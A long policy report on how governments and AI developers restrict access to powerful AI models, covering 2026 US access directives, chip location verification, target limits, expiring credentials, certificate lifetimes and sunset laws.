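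Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, the day it announced the model, and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has since made Fable 5.2 generally available too. Unlike GPT-5.6, Fable 5.1 therefore launched publicly without first being previewed by selected customers. Officials probably still tested both models before release, given Anthropic's promise in June, but the launches alone don't show that they did.

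It is harder to find out what happened to the trusted partners. In July two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could have the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). According to Quartz, a new government clearinghouse named Gold Eagle would decide who got access. A White House official denied that it approves releases. By September membership was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies were confused about the programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

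It is unclear whether the government still keeps such a list. The joint government review for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier could be the same programme under another name or a separate arrangement.

The administration could settle much of this by publishing the framework. The document is not classified, but an official told reporters this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), and the framework was apparently still unpublished in early December. Gizmodo reported that officials also told CAISI to pause its public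 reports on the models it tests while agencies carry out the June order, and that pause has no fixed end date either.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right argue that the United States now licenses advanced AI models in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system involuntary licensing and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer. Kessler came close to confirming this in July, when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order.

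When reporters wrote that OpenAI had received a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light, according to Fortune (2026).

The two sides disagree mainly about whether OpenAI could have refused. OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government forced the best models of its main rival, Anthropic, off the market, which would have made refusal look risky. But OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). So fear of the same treatment doesn't explain why OpenAI started cooperating, though it may explain why it accepted terms it disliked.

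Some critics suspect a political motive. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February, when the department labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the June directive was meant more to hurt Anthropic than to address the model's danger. The timing fits, but two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud. This suggests that officials were also worried about the models.

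Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other party. Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. Most companies that have read the framework are large, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that firms that officials did not brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

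Other critics want the government to have more formal power. Another article in Just Security argues that the order lays a good foundation for reviewing models but should have made the review binding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) similarly supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Several bills in Congress would try to create such a process.

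"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in late June, when OpenAI could not add a customer to its preview without the government's agreement. There is less evidence that it describes what came after. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 straight to the public, and nobody outside the process can tell whether the company needed permission, asked for it without needing to, or only informed the government. The Commerce Department has not given up the power it claimed on 12 June and could send another such letter without warning.

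## Can access be confined to a place?

A developer can confine a model's use to a particular network fairly well, but can only loosely confine it to a country. Whether the developer can confine the model to particular targets depends mostly on who runs the tools that reach them.

A place limit can mean four things, and each suits a different risk. For the hospital in the earlier example, they are:

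- The user's position: the engineers may use the model only from the hospital building, or only from inside the United States. This suits rules about countries, such as sanctions, and can keep outsiders from seeing the screen.
- The computer's position: the machine that runs the model must stay in an approved data centre or country. This matters when someone might smuggle chips or move a copy of the model weights.
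- The network: requests must come from the hospital's own network. This protects against stolen credentials.
- The target: the model may scan only the hospital's systems. This protects everyone else from the hospital's engineers.

The user, the network they log in through, the model and its target can all be in different places. An engineer at home in Canada could log in through a hospital's network and ask a model running in Virginia to scan a supplier's server in Ohio.

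### Where is the user?

Websites usually estimate a visitor's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Commercial databases match blocks of addresses to places. Some entries are wrong or out of date, but relays, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), are a bigger problem. When a user sends traffic through a relay, the website receives only the relay's address, so someone in Moscow who rents a relay in Chicago appears to be in Chicago.

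A website can also request the device's location from the browser. Browsers determine it from GPS, nearby Wi-Fi networks or the IP address, in an order that each browser's maker chooses, according to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018). But the user's own device reports the location, and the user can change what it reports.

Locating users by IP address stops careless users and gives a company some evidence that it tried to follow the law. It is weak protection against a foreign intelligence service, which can easily rent a relay. It also can't establish nationality, which is why Anthropic could not use it to comply with the June directive.

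### Which network did the request come from?

An allowlist of network addresses, like the one for GPT-6 Cyber's API, is much harder to fool than a location database because the server only compares the address with a list instead of estimating where it is. A thief could put a false return address on a request, but the server would send its reply to that address, not to the thief, and the connection would fail.

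This is good evidence that a request passed through the hospital's network, but not that anyone was in the hospital. Staff who work from home through the hospital's VPN have the same outgoing address as staff at their desks. An attacker who has taken over a hospital computer has that address too. If the hospital sends its requests through a cloud service, other customers may share the address, although they would still need the hospital's credential.

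The hospital could tie access more closely to a physical place by reserving a separate network address for wired computers in one room and blocking remote logins to them. It would then have to control who enters the room.

### Supervised secure rooms

For decades, statistical agencies have restricted access to confidential data to secure rooms. In the United States, researchers who need confidential records about people or businesses can apply to work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center. They sit at terminals in a locked room while the data stays on government servers. Staff review the results before researchers can take them away, to prevent anyone from identifying a person or firm from a published table.

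A room like this can control things that a network check can't, such as who sees the screen and which files leave. Because such rooms have long been used for confidential records, they are a credible way to prevent casual copying, though people can still remember what they read. For AI access, a developer or government could register rooms one by one, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already do.

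The comparison with statistics has an important weakness, because a security team needs to take away the list of flaws, which is the dangerous part, while a researcher takes away only an average, which is usually harmless, and leaves the sensitive records behind. Reviewers could release only the repairs, but a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw by comparing the repaired software with the old version. A locked room is also awkward for a hospital that needs to scan a live network every day. It would better suit less frequent work, such as testing a new model's ability to design attacks against an isolated copy of a system.

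### Can a chip prove where it is?

When the hospital uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer already knows where the computer is. Location checks matter more when someone else holds the hardware, for example when a developer lets a foreign partner run a copy of the model. Most work on these checks aims instead to stop smugglers from moving advanced AI chips to China.

Most proposals rely on timing a signal. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which identifies the chip. GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to pass through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

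Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent only 5 of them travelling in each direction:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The real distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and equipment takes time to respond.

Suppose an exporter is allowed to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, which has a landmark server. A 10-millisecond reply from a chip rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away. A 30-millisecond reply means the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. That range includes much of southern China, but the reply doesn't show that the chip is there. The chip could be next door to the landmark on a slow connection, or its owner could have added the delay deliberately by sending the traffic a long way round.

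The delay in a chip's reply can therefore prove that the chip is near a landmark, but never that it is far away. To show that a chip is not in China, the owner has to show that it is close to a landmark somewhere else. A regulator can treat a slow reply as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of smuggling.

Measurements from several landmarks narrow down where the chip can be, since it must lie within the maximum distance from each one. Congestion and indirect routes make delay a less reliable measure of distance (*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025).

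### Ways to cheat the clock

Owners can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than physics allows. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could shorten response times by using private fibre lines and fast connections. This is possible because ordinary internet traffic takes longer than the physical minimum. A checker that relies on typical delays might conclude that a 10-millisecond reply came from 500 km away when it came from 900 km away over an unusually direct line.

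A checker can avoid this mistake by always assuming the fastest possible route, though this makes its estimates less precise. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond and have to go there and back, so a device that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 km away. This still rules out mainland China in the Kuala Lumpur example.

A smuggler could also fake the chip's identity. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key. A different computer near the landmark could then use the key to reply on time while the real chip was in another country. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests did not measure location. An attacker who takes control of a landmark server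 can also falsify the timing measurements.

The checks also work only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so they would miss a theft from a warehouse. Physical inspection can fill that gap, but inspectors can be fooled too. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro put labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to replace machines already smuggled to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which an owner would struggle to do if the chips were in another country.

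### How accurate are the checks in practice?

No developer or government appears to have published figures on how accurately a trial located AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for locating Nvidia's H100 chip. The closest measurement comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which describes a service that used network delays to locate internet addresses rather than AI chips. It was accurate to within 100 km over a large part of the area covered.

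Nvidia has gone furthest in practice. It introduced a tool named Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool if they rent out Nvidia chips. It has not said when the requirement will start. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Decoder's *nvidia develops location tracking for ai chips* reported that the tool's location feature can indicate which country a chip is in, about as accurately as other internet-based services.

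The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of timing checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance changes the round-trip time by about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, and it would not be enough to confine a model to one hospital building.

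Researchers disagree about how effective the method is. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and estimate that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* also concludes that timing checks, backed by physical inspections, are the best available approach, but it describes "significant shortcomings" that it says policymakers have neglected. It predicts that the checks will generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. Using the checks for those purposes seems safer, at least until someone publishes results from a trial in which people tried to cheat.

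### Will US law require location checks?

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to requiring some form of check on exported AI chips but had not passed the law. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of the AI chips they export or keep checking inventories of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Leaders had not yet released the final text, but the measure will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more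 than half a century.

The drafted bill might not require timing checks, since it would also allow facility inspections or company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements.

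The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" audits as one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that a company could move incriminating equipment if it knew when inspectors were coming. The objection is sound, but the department could address it by making the audits random.

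Even a perfect check on a chip would not show who was using it. A company in Beijing can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving anything. In November 2026 the Commerce Department addressed this with a rule based on where the renter is headquartered. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that overseas data centres now need a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

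### Which systems may the model act on?

When someone has permission to use cybersecurity capabilities, the target often matters more than the user's location. If a hospital engineer scans the hospital's own network from a hotel in Toronto, the main danger is that someone steals the laptop. An attack by the same engineer on a supplier's billing server would do the supplier as much harm from the hospital's most secure room as from anywhere else.

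To enforce a target limit, a developer first has to know which systems the customer controls. Companies that issue website certificates have solved a version of this problem for hundreds of millions of websites. The issuer sends the applicant a random code and asks the applicant to put it in the website's public address record or on a particular page. If the code appears there, the applicant controls the site. An AI developer could run the same test before letting its model scan the hospital's website.

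The test proves control, which is not the same as ownership. An attacker who has broken into a website can publish the code too. The hospital may also control a page on a server that belongs to a hosting company, which may not have agreed to an attack on the server itself. In that case the developer would need the hosting company's written permission and should confirm it with the company directly. Addresses also change hands, particularly in cloud services, so the developer would have to repeat the test during the grant.

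Internal networks are harder to verify. Many organisations use the same private addresses, so an address such as 10.0.0.5 could refer to a machine in almost any of them, and no public record shows whose it is. The hospital could install a small program inside its network and require the model to connect through it. This would show that someone with access to the network had agreed to the scan, but not that the hospital owned every machine on it, since a medical scanner made by an outside firm might also be connected.

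If the model acts through tools that the developer runs, the developer can enforce a verified list of targets by having those tools block connections to any other address. This is much stronger than asking the model to stay within its limits, because the block doesn't depend on the model understanding or obeying an instruction.

The control fails when the model only writes text. If the hospital's engineer asks for a program that exploits a flaw, copies it to a laptop and runs it against the supplier, the developer's tools cannot check the target. The same problem arises when a customer uploads software for the model to examine, since many organisations may run identical copies. A developer that wants a firm limit on targets therefore has to keep the attack code inside its own tools and give the user only the results. This would rule out some legitimate work, such as testing equipment that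 has no internet connection.

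## Can technology make access expire?

A server can enforce an end date more reliably than a limit on place, because enforcing the date requires only an accurate clock. The server can't determine whether the user still needs access or take back what the user has already copied.

### How a short-lived credential works

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has a 30-day grant, and the developer issues credentials that last one hour.

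1. Issue: an engineer signs in. The developer's sign-in server confirms that the grant is still in force and sends back a token, a short piece of data that names the user, the permitted model and an end time one hour away. The server signs the token, so any change to the end time would make the signature invalid.
2. Check: the engineer's software attaches the token to every request. The server that runs the model verifies the signature and compares the end time with its own clock.
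3. Lapse: after an hour the end time has passed, and the server rejects the token.
4. Fresh issue: the engineer's software asks the sign-in server for a new token. On day 31 the server refuses, so the last token stops working within an hour of the grant's end.

The idea comes from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989), which addressed a problem with shared files. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server to avoid fetching them each time. When someone changed a file, the server had to stop every workstation from using its old copy. It could send each one a message, but a workstation that had lost its connection would never receive it.

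Their solution was to give each workstation a lease, meaning "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". In their example, a workstation gets a 10-second lease on a program. It can use its own copy during that time, but after the lease expires it has to check with the server first. Before installing a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire and then installs the new version.

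Access with an expiry time ends on schedule even if later messages are lost, because both sides know the end time from the start. With revocation, access continues if the message ending it is lost. Gray and Cheriton compare leases with the Andrew file system, which relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notice was lost, a workstation could keep using an outdated file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

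Leases do depend on clocks. A workstation with a slow clock might keep using a lease that the server considers finished, so Gray and Cheriton subtract a margin:

usable time = term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If a 10-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the allowance is 0.5 seconds, the workstation can rely on the lease for 9.4 seconds. When an AI model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer's clocks matter, so a customer can't extend access by turning back the clock on a laptop.

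Short terms can also add little overhead. In Gray and Cheriton's record of one workstation's file use, 10-second leases produced 4.5% more server traffic than leases that never expired.

### How short should the term be?

If the need for access ends at a random moment in a term of T days, half the term remains on average:

average unneeded access = T ÷ 2 days

renewals per year = 365 ÷ T

| Term | Average unneeded access | Renewals per year |
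|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | about 4 |
| 30 days | 15 days | about 12 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | about 52 |

Halving the unneeded access doubles the number of renewals. That hardly matters if software handles them, but it matters a great deal if a person has to review each one.

The calculation assumes that nobody renews access after the need has ended. Suppose instead that each unneeded renewal has a probability p of going through anyway. Then:

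average unneeded access = T ÷ 2 + T × p ÷ (1 − p)

At any given error rate, a shorter term leaves less unneeded access, but a reviewer who sees the same request every week will probably look at it less carefully. If reviewers wrongly renew unneeded access nine times in ten at weekly reviews, it lasts another 66.5 days on average, about the same as the 67.5 days it lasts if they wrongly renew it one time in five at quarterly reviews. If software renews everything, access never ends, however short the term.

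### What happened with website certificates?

Website certificates are the largest test of expiry against revocation. Browsers enforce certificates' end dates consistently, but they are much worse at noticing revocations.

*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) looked for certificates that still worked after the holder should have lost them. For example, someone who sells a web address may keep a valid certificate for it, and could use the certificate to impersonate the new owner's site. An attacker could buy an address, get a 13-month certificate and return the address for a refund. The largest group of these certificates came from websites that had changed hosting provider. Over three months in 2022, the web services company Cloudflare may have kept working certificates for about 695,000 web addresses whose owners had stopped using its services. The researchers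 had no data on whether anyone misused such certificates.

Revocation would have helped little. According to Ma and colleagues, Chrome and Edge did not check whether ordinary certificates had been revoked. Firefox and Safari could check, but a browser that checks will often accept a certificate if it gets no answer, so an attacker who controls the connection can block the check.

Issuers also often fail to revoke certificates. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (2026), Ferry, Valadon and colleagues matched private keys accidentally published online with the certificates that relied on them. Anyone who finds such a key can impersonate the website that uses it. In September 2025, 2,622 of the leaked keys still had unexpired certificates, and the researchers found only 80 revocations. They sent more than 4,300 warning emails, and about 9% of the organisations they contacted replied.

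Browser makers have since improved their checks. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of revoked certificates that Mozilla updates every 12 hours, while Chrome uses a shorter list of high-risk ones. But the industry has mostly turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules, voted with no votes against to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) explains that revocation requires several parties to act and often doesn't happen on time, whereas end dates are "incredibly reliable".

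The formula above implies that the change will cut average unneeded validity from 199 days to 23.5. Ma and colleagues tested shorter limits by taking real certificates that had stayed valid after they should have ended and moving their end dates earlier. A 90-day limit removed 75% to 87% of the unneeded days, depending on why the certificate should have ended. The formula gives a 77% cut for a change from 398 days to 90. The match is partly luck, because the certificates did not all start with 398-day terms, but it suggests the formula is a reasonable guide.

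Some issuers offer certificates with shorter lifetimes than the rules require. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announced optional certificates that last 160 hours. Let's Encrypt does not plan to make them the default, because many website owners have not fully automated their renewals. Its default certificate lifetime will fall from 90 days to 45.

### Can access end when nobody uses it?

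Google's Android phone software ends an app's access after disuse instead of on a fixed date. Since Android 11, if someone hasn't used an app for a few months, the phone withdraws the app's permission to use things like the camera, location or contacts. The app has to ask again if the person returns to it. In May 2021, *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in the previous 14 days. Google began extending the feature to billions of older devices in December 2021, according to *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021).

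The automatic checks work even if nobody knows about them. None of the phone users or app developers who took part in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) mentioned them, and many of the users did not know how to remove a permission themselves.

The rule has gaps. App developers can ask users to switch it off, and some apps that employers manage are exempt. Android Developers' *App hibernation* also explains that an app can count as in use without anyone opening it, for instance when another app calls on it. An AI grant would have the same problem if the hospital set up a nightly scan and forgot about it, because the scan would keep the grant from expiring even if nobody read the results.

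Revoking permissions after disuse also doesn't stop an app from gaining new ones while people are still using it. Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one, an update can add others from the same group without asking. An app that reads text messages to collect login codes could gain the ability to send messages. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had added permissions this way. They confirmed on phones running Android 16 that no prompt appears.

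Anthropic's cyber programme works similarly when it adds a stronger model to an existing approval. Telling the customer about each addition would be an easy improvement. Akanji and colleagues built a small app that notified the user of silent additions. On one phone, it sent 23 notices in 96 days, about one every four days.

### How long does workplace access outlast the job?

Employers usually rely on revoking access, but independent audits show that they often forget to. The US Department of Homeland Security requires its offices to end access immediately when someone leaves, and its procedures allow 18 hours to cancel the person's identity card. Auditors examined 137,375 cardholders who left between the 2018 and 2021 fiscal years. The department cancelled 51% of their cards on time and 22% late, and may never have cancelled the other 27%, according to FedAgent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating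 Access for Former Employees, Contractors*. The cards can last six years, so if people leave at random points in that period, a forgotten card keeps working for another three years on average.

Computer accounts at the department's agencies showed the same problem:

- At Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 159 of 190 former staff still had access after their last day, and 25 accounts still worked at least 45 days later, as Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023) reported.
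- At Citizenship and Immigration Services, 98 of 297 former staff in a statistical sample still had network access, according to HSToday.
- At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, 75% of the former staff accounts that auditors examined stayed active past the last working day, as HSToday also reported.

Audits don't seem to fix the problem permanently. TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax agency, reported it in *Former Employees Had Access to Internal Revenue Service Credit Cards and Computers* (2000) and again in *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024).

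Access should be easiest to withdraw when someone leaves, because the departure has a date and the personnel office knows about it. When a project winds down or someone changes roles, there may be no clear moment that prompts anyone to act. In *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (2009), Schneier cites a very rough and now dated estimate that 50% to 90% of employees in large organisations have more access than they need, and adds that organisations almost never withdraw access once they have given it.

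Software often has too much access as well. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared what 789 cloud applications were allowed to do with what they needed, and found excess permissions in 47.7% of them. An end date alone wouldn't fix this, because even a credential that expired every hour could be renewed with the same excess permissions.

### A token can expire while the approval continues

Many services let software renew a token without involving the user. The engineer signs in once, and the program then collects a new token every hour. If the hospital's token lasts one hour and its approval lasts three years, the software would renew the token about 26,000 times. A security report could truthfully state that all credentials expire within an hour, even though nobody had reconsidered the approval since it was granted.

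Gray and Cheriton noticed in 1989 that a workstation can save time by renewing its leases before they run out, but an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using. Ma and colleagues warn that automatic renewal can likewise extend a website certificate that its owner no longer needs. In an extreme case, Ferry and colleagues found a single leaked key behind 4,614 certificates over three years. Replacing the certificates didn't fix the leak because the new ones relied on the same key.

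The solution is to give the approval its own end date and have the sign-in server check that date before issuing each token. No token should expire after the approval does. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such date, and Anthropic's seven-day limit covers only the API key.

The CA/Browser Forum's new rules separate these two periods. By 2029, a certificate may last up to 47 days, but an issuer may rely on a check of who controls the website only if the check is no more than 10 days old. An owner who renews every 47 days will therefore have to pass a new check each time. An AI developer could similarly refuse to issue tokens if nobody has reviewed the approval in the past 90 days.

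The comparison is imperfect because a computer can confirm that someone controls a website, but not that a hospital still needs a hacking tool. It could check some related facts, such as whether the engineer still works there, whether anyone has used the model in the past month, and whether the security project is still open. A developer could renew access automatically if all of these are true and send doubtful cases to a person. This would catch abandoned grants, but not an active team that has switched to unapproved work.

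### What does an end date fail to reach?

A server can refuse new requests, but it can't control the answers it has already sent. When the hospital's grant ends, its engineers still have any reports, code and lists of unrepaired flaws they saved. The developer can require them to delete these files, but usually can't check that they have. It could instead keep the results on its own servers and let engineers read them there, though they could still copy what was on the screen.

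A certificate's expiry also doesn't protect old traffic that a thief has already recorded. Ferry and colleagues point out that a thief with a website's private key may be able to decrypt old traffic, particularly from before modern encryption methods became common.

A model trained on another model's answers also outlasts access to the original. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone with a copy of the examples can still train on them. Retiring GPT-5.5-Cyber in 2027 won't affect answers that customers have saved. The query quotas that Shevlane suggests can slow this copying only while customers have access.

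Access is hardest to end once someone has copied the model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a copy on a public forum. Meta could stop approving applicants, but it could not make the copies stop working.

### Could a chip or a model stop without a fresh licence?

Some researchers want local copies to expire too, by making the chip or the weights depend on a licence that someone has to renew.

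In 2024 the researcher James Petrie described a chip design called offline licensing. A regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for a particular chip. The chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, would check the signature and stop the chip from working once the licence ran out. Like a lease, the licence would expire without the chip having to receive a message. The chip's clock would be harder to trust than one on a developer's server, because the chip's owner might be able to turn it back. A licence could avoid this problem by covering a set number of calculations instead of a set number of days.

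Petrie thought a firmware update could add licensing to some existing chips within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features, including protection against reinstalling older firmware. An owner with the right equipment might still defeat the licensing by tampering with the hardware, but would have to tamper with every chip.

The obstacles are partly commercial and political. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should not have kill switches, because hackers or hostile governments could exploit the switches. If a hospital's chips needed a monthly licence, a failure at the licensing office could shut down the hospital's computers. As of 2026, no major chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its licence. The nearest commercial product is probably Intel's On Demand service, which lets customers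 pay to unlock extra features on some server processors. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence locates chips, which is a much smaller step than disabling them.

Encrypted weights are closer to practical use. The developer sends the customer an encrypted copy of the model, and a separate server holds the key. Before releasing the key, the server checks that the customer's machine is running approved software in a protected part of the processor, which is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading the weights. After the end date, the server stops releasing the key, so the customer can't load the model again. A copy already running may continue until someone restarts the machine, unless the software has to fetch a new key at regular intervals.

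Chipmakers already sell the main parts of such a system. Nvidia introduced this kind of protected processing with the H100, mainly so that companies could handle confidential data on rented machines. It is less secure against a customer who has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with that access could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost under $1,000, and could then defeat Nvidia's protection too. A customer who extracted the weights even once would have a copy that needed no key and never expired.

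## Do laws with an expiry date expire?

Some do, often after Congress has renewed them several times. Nobody appears to have counted how often US laws with end dates lapse. In 2007 Gersen had only examples, some of laws that lapsed and some of laws that were renewed. Congress let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, but it extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. It made extensive changes to the Superfund toxic waste clean-up programme when renewing it in 1986, but it has renewed other programmes changing only the date.

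### Who needs the votes?

In the United States, passing or repealing a law takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature. Suppose 50 senators support a surveillance law and 50 oppose it. Neither side has 60 votes, so the law stays in force if it is permanent and lapses if it has an end date.

Gersen describes this as a shift in when political effort is needed. Supporters of a permanent law do most of the work when they pass it and then only have to block repeal, while supporters of a temporary law have to work to renew it when it expires. Until then, opponents have little reason to push for repeal, because they can wait and block renewal with less effort. Gersen finds no reason to think that either kind of law always takes more effort in total.

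Expiry dates also take up legislators' time. According to research that Gersen cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs in 1992. A committee with many deadlines can give less attention to each, which probably makes a quick renewal more tempting.

The chance of renewal matters far more than the length of the term. If each renewal has the same probability r of going through, then on average:

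expected life of the law = term ÷ (1 − r)

A five-year law with a 50% chance of renewal at each expiry lasts ten years on average. If the chance is 90%, the average is 50 years. The hospital's 30-day grant in the earlier example would last 600 days on average if the developer approved 95% of renewals. If each renewal makes the next one easier, as Eyal-Cohen argues, the true averages would be higher.

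### What have researchers measured?

Several studies test the effects of sunset clauses, but they measure whether bills pass, whether people like them, or whether the economy grows, none of which shows that laws lapse.

In a 2015 article on the 110th US Congress (2007 to 2009), Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel suggest that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to become law. This may be because end dates win votes, or because sponsors put them on the kinds of bill that usually pass anyway, such as routine extensions of spending programmes.

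Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested the first explanation with an experiment on the public. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read one version of a proposed law and asked how much they supported it. The versions varied in three ways:

- End date: none, a fixed date, or an end that depended on an evaluation of the law.
- Topic: drug overdoses, or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.
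- Politics: liberal, conservative or neutral.

End dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal ones. This result doesn't contradict Fagan and Bilgel's, because the participants were not legislators, who bargain with each other and face voters.

The experiment also suggests why an end date can reassure people. When a conservative law had one, liberals were more confident that a future Congress would change it if it proved ineffective. But Congress might renew the law out of habit, without the review that liberals had counted on when they supported it.

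Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt studied economic growth in US states from 1963 to 2022. Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises their 2025 paper, which separates three kinds of sunset:

- Agency-based: a government agency closes unless the legislature votes to keep it. Colorado passed one of the first such laws in 1976, and about half the states followed.
- Rule-based: regulations expire unless the legislature renews them. In Tennessee, new rules lapse within a year.
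- Executive-led: the governor's office clears out old rules. In 2019 Idaho's legislators went home without passing the yearly bill that kept the state's regulations in force, and the governor decided which ones to reissue.

Jones and Quandt compared changes in states that adopted sunsets with changes in states that had not. They also compared some states with a "synthetic" version, a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path beforehand. Agency-based sunsets were associated with an average rise in output per person of about 27%, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. Tennessee gained about $3,000 per person relative to its synthetic version. The results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge.

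The 27% figure is hard to believe. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year over the long run, so reviewing state agencies would have had to more than double a state's normal growth for a decade. According to the Archbridge Institute, which published Quandt's own summary, the average effect became meaningfully smaller when the researchers left out states without a good match. The largest estimates come from some early adopters, and other groups of states show smaller or even negative effects.

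Even if the growth were real, it would not show how many agencies closed. Quandt's summary suggests that few did after the first round. The gains tapered off after about five years, which Quandt attributes to early reviews clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies and the survivors then learning how to get through a review. In a 1982 passage that Gersen quotes, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote that sunset laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislators would probably have repealed anyway.

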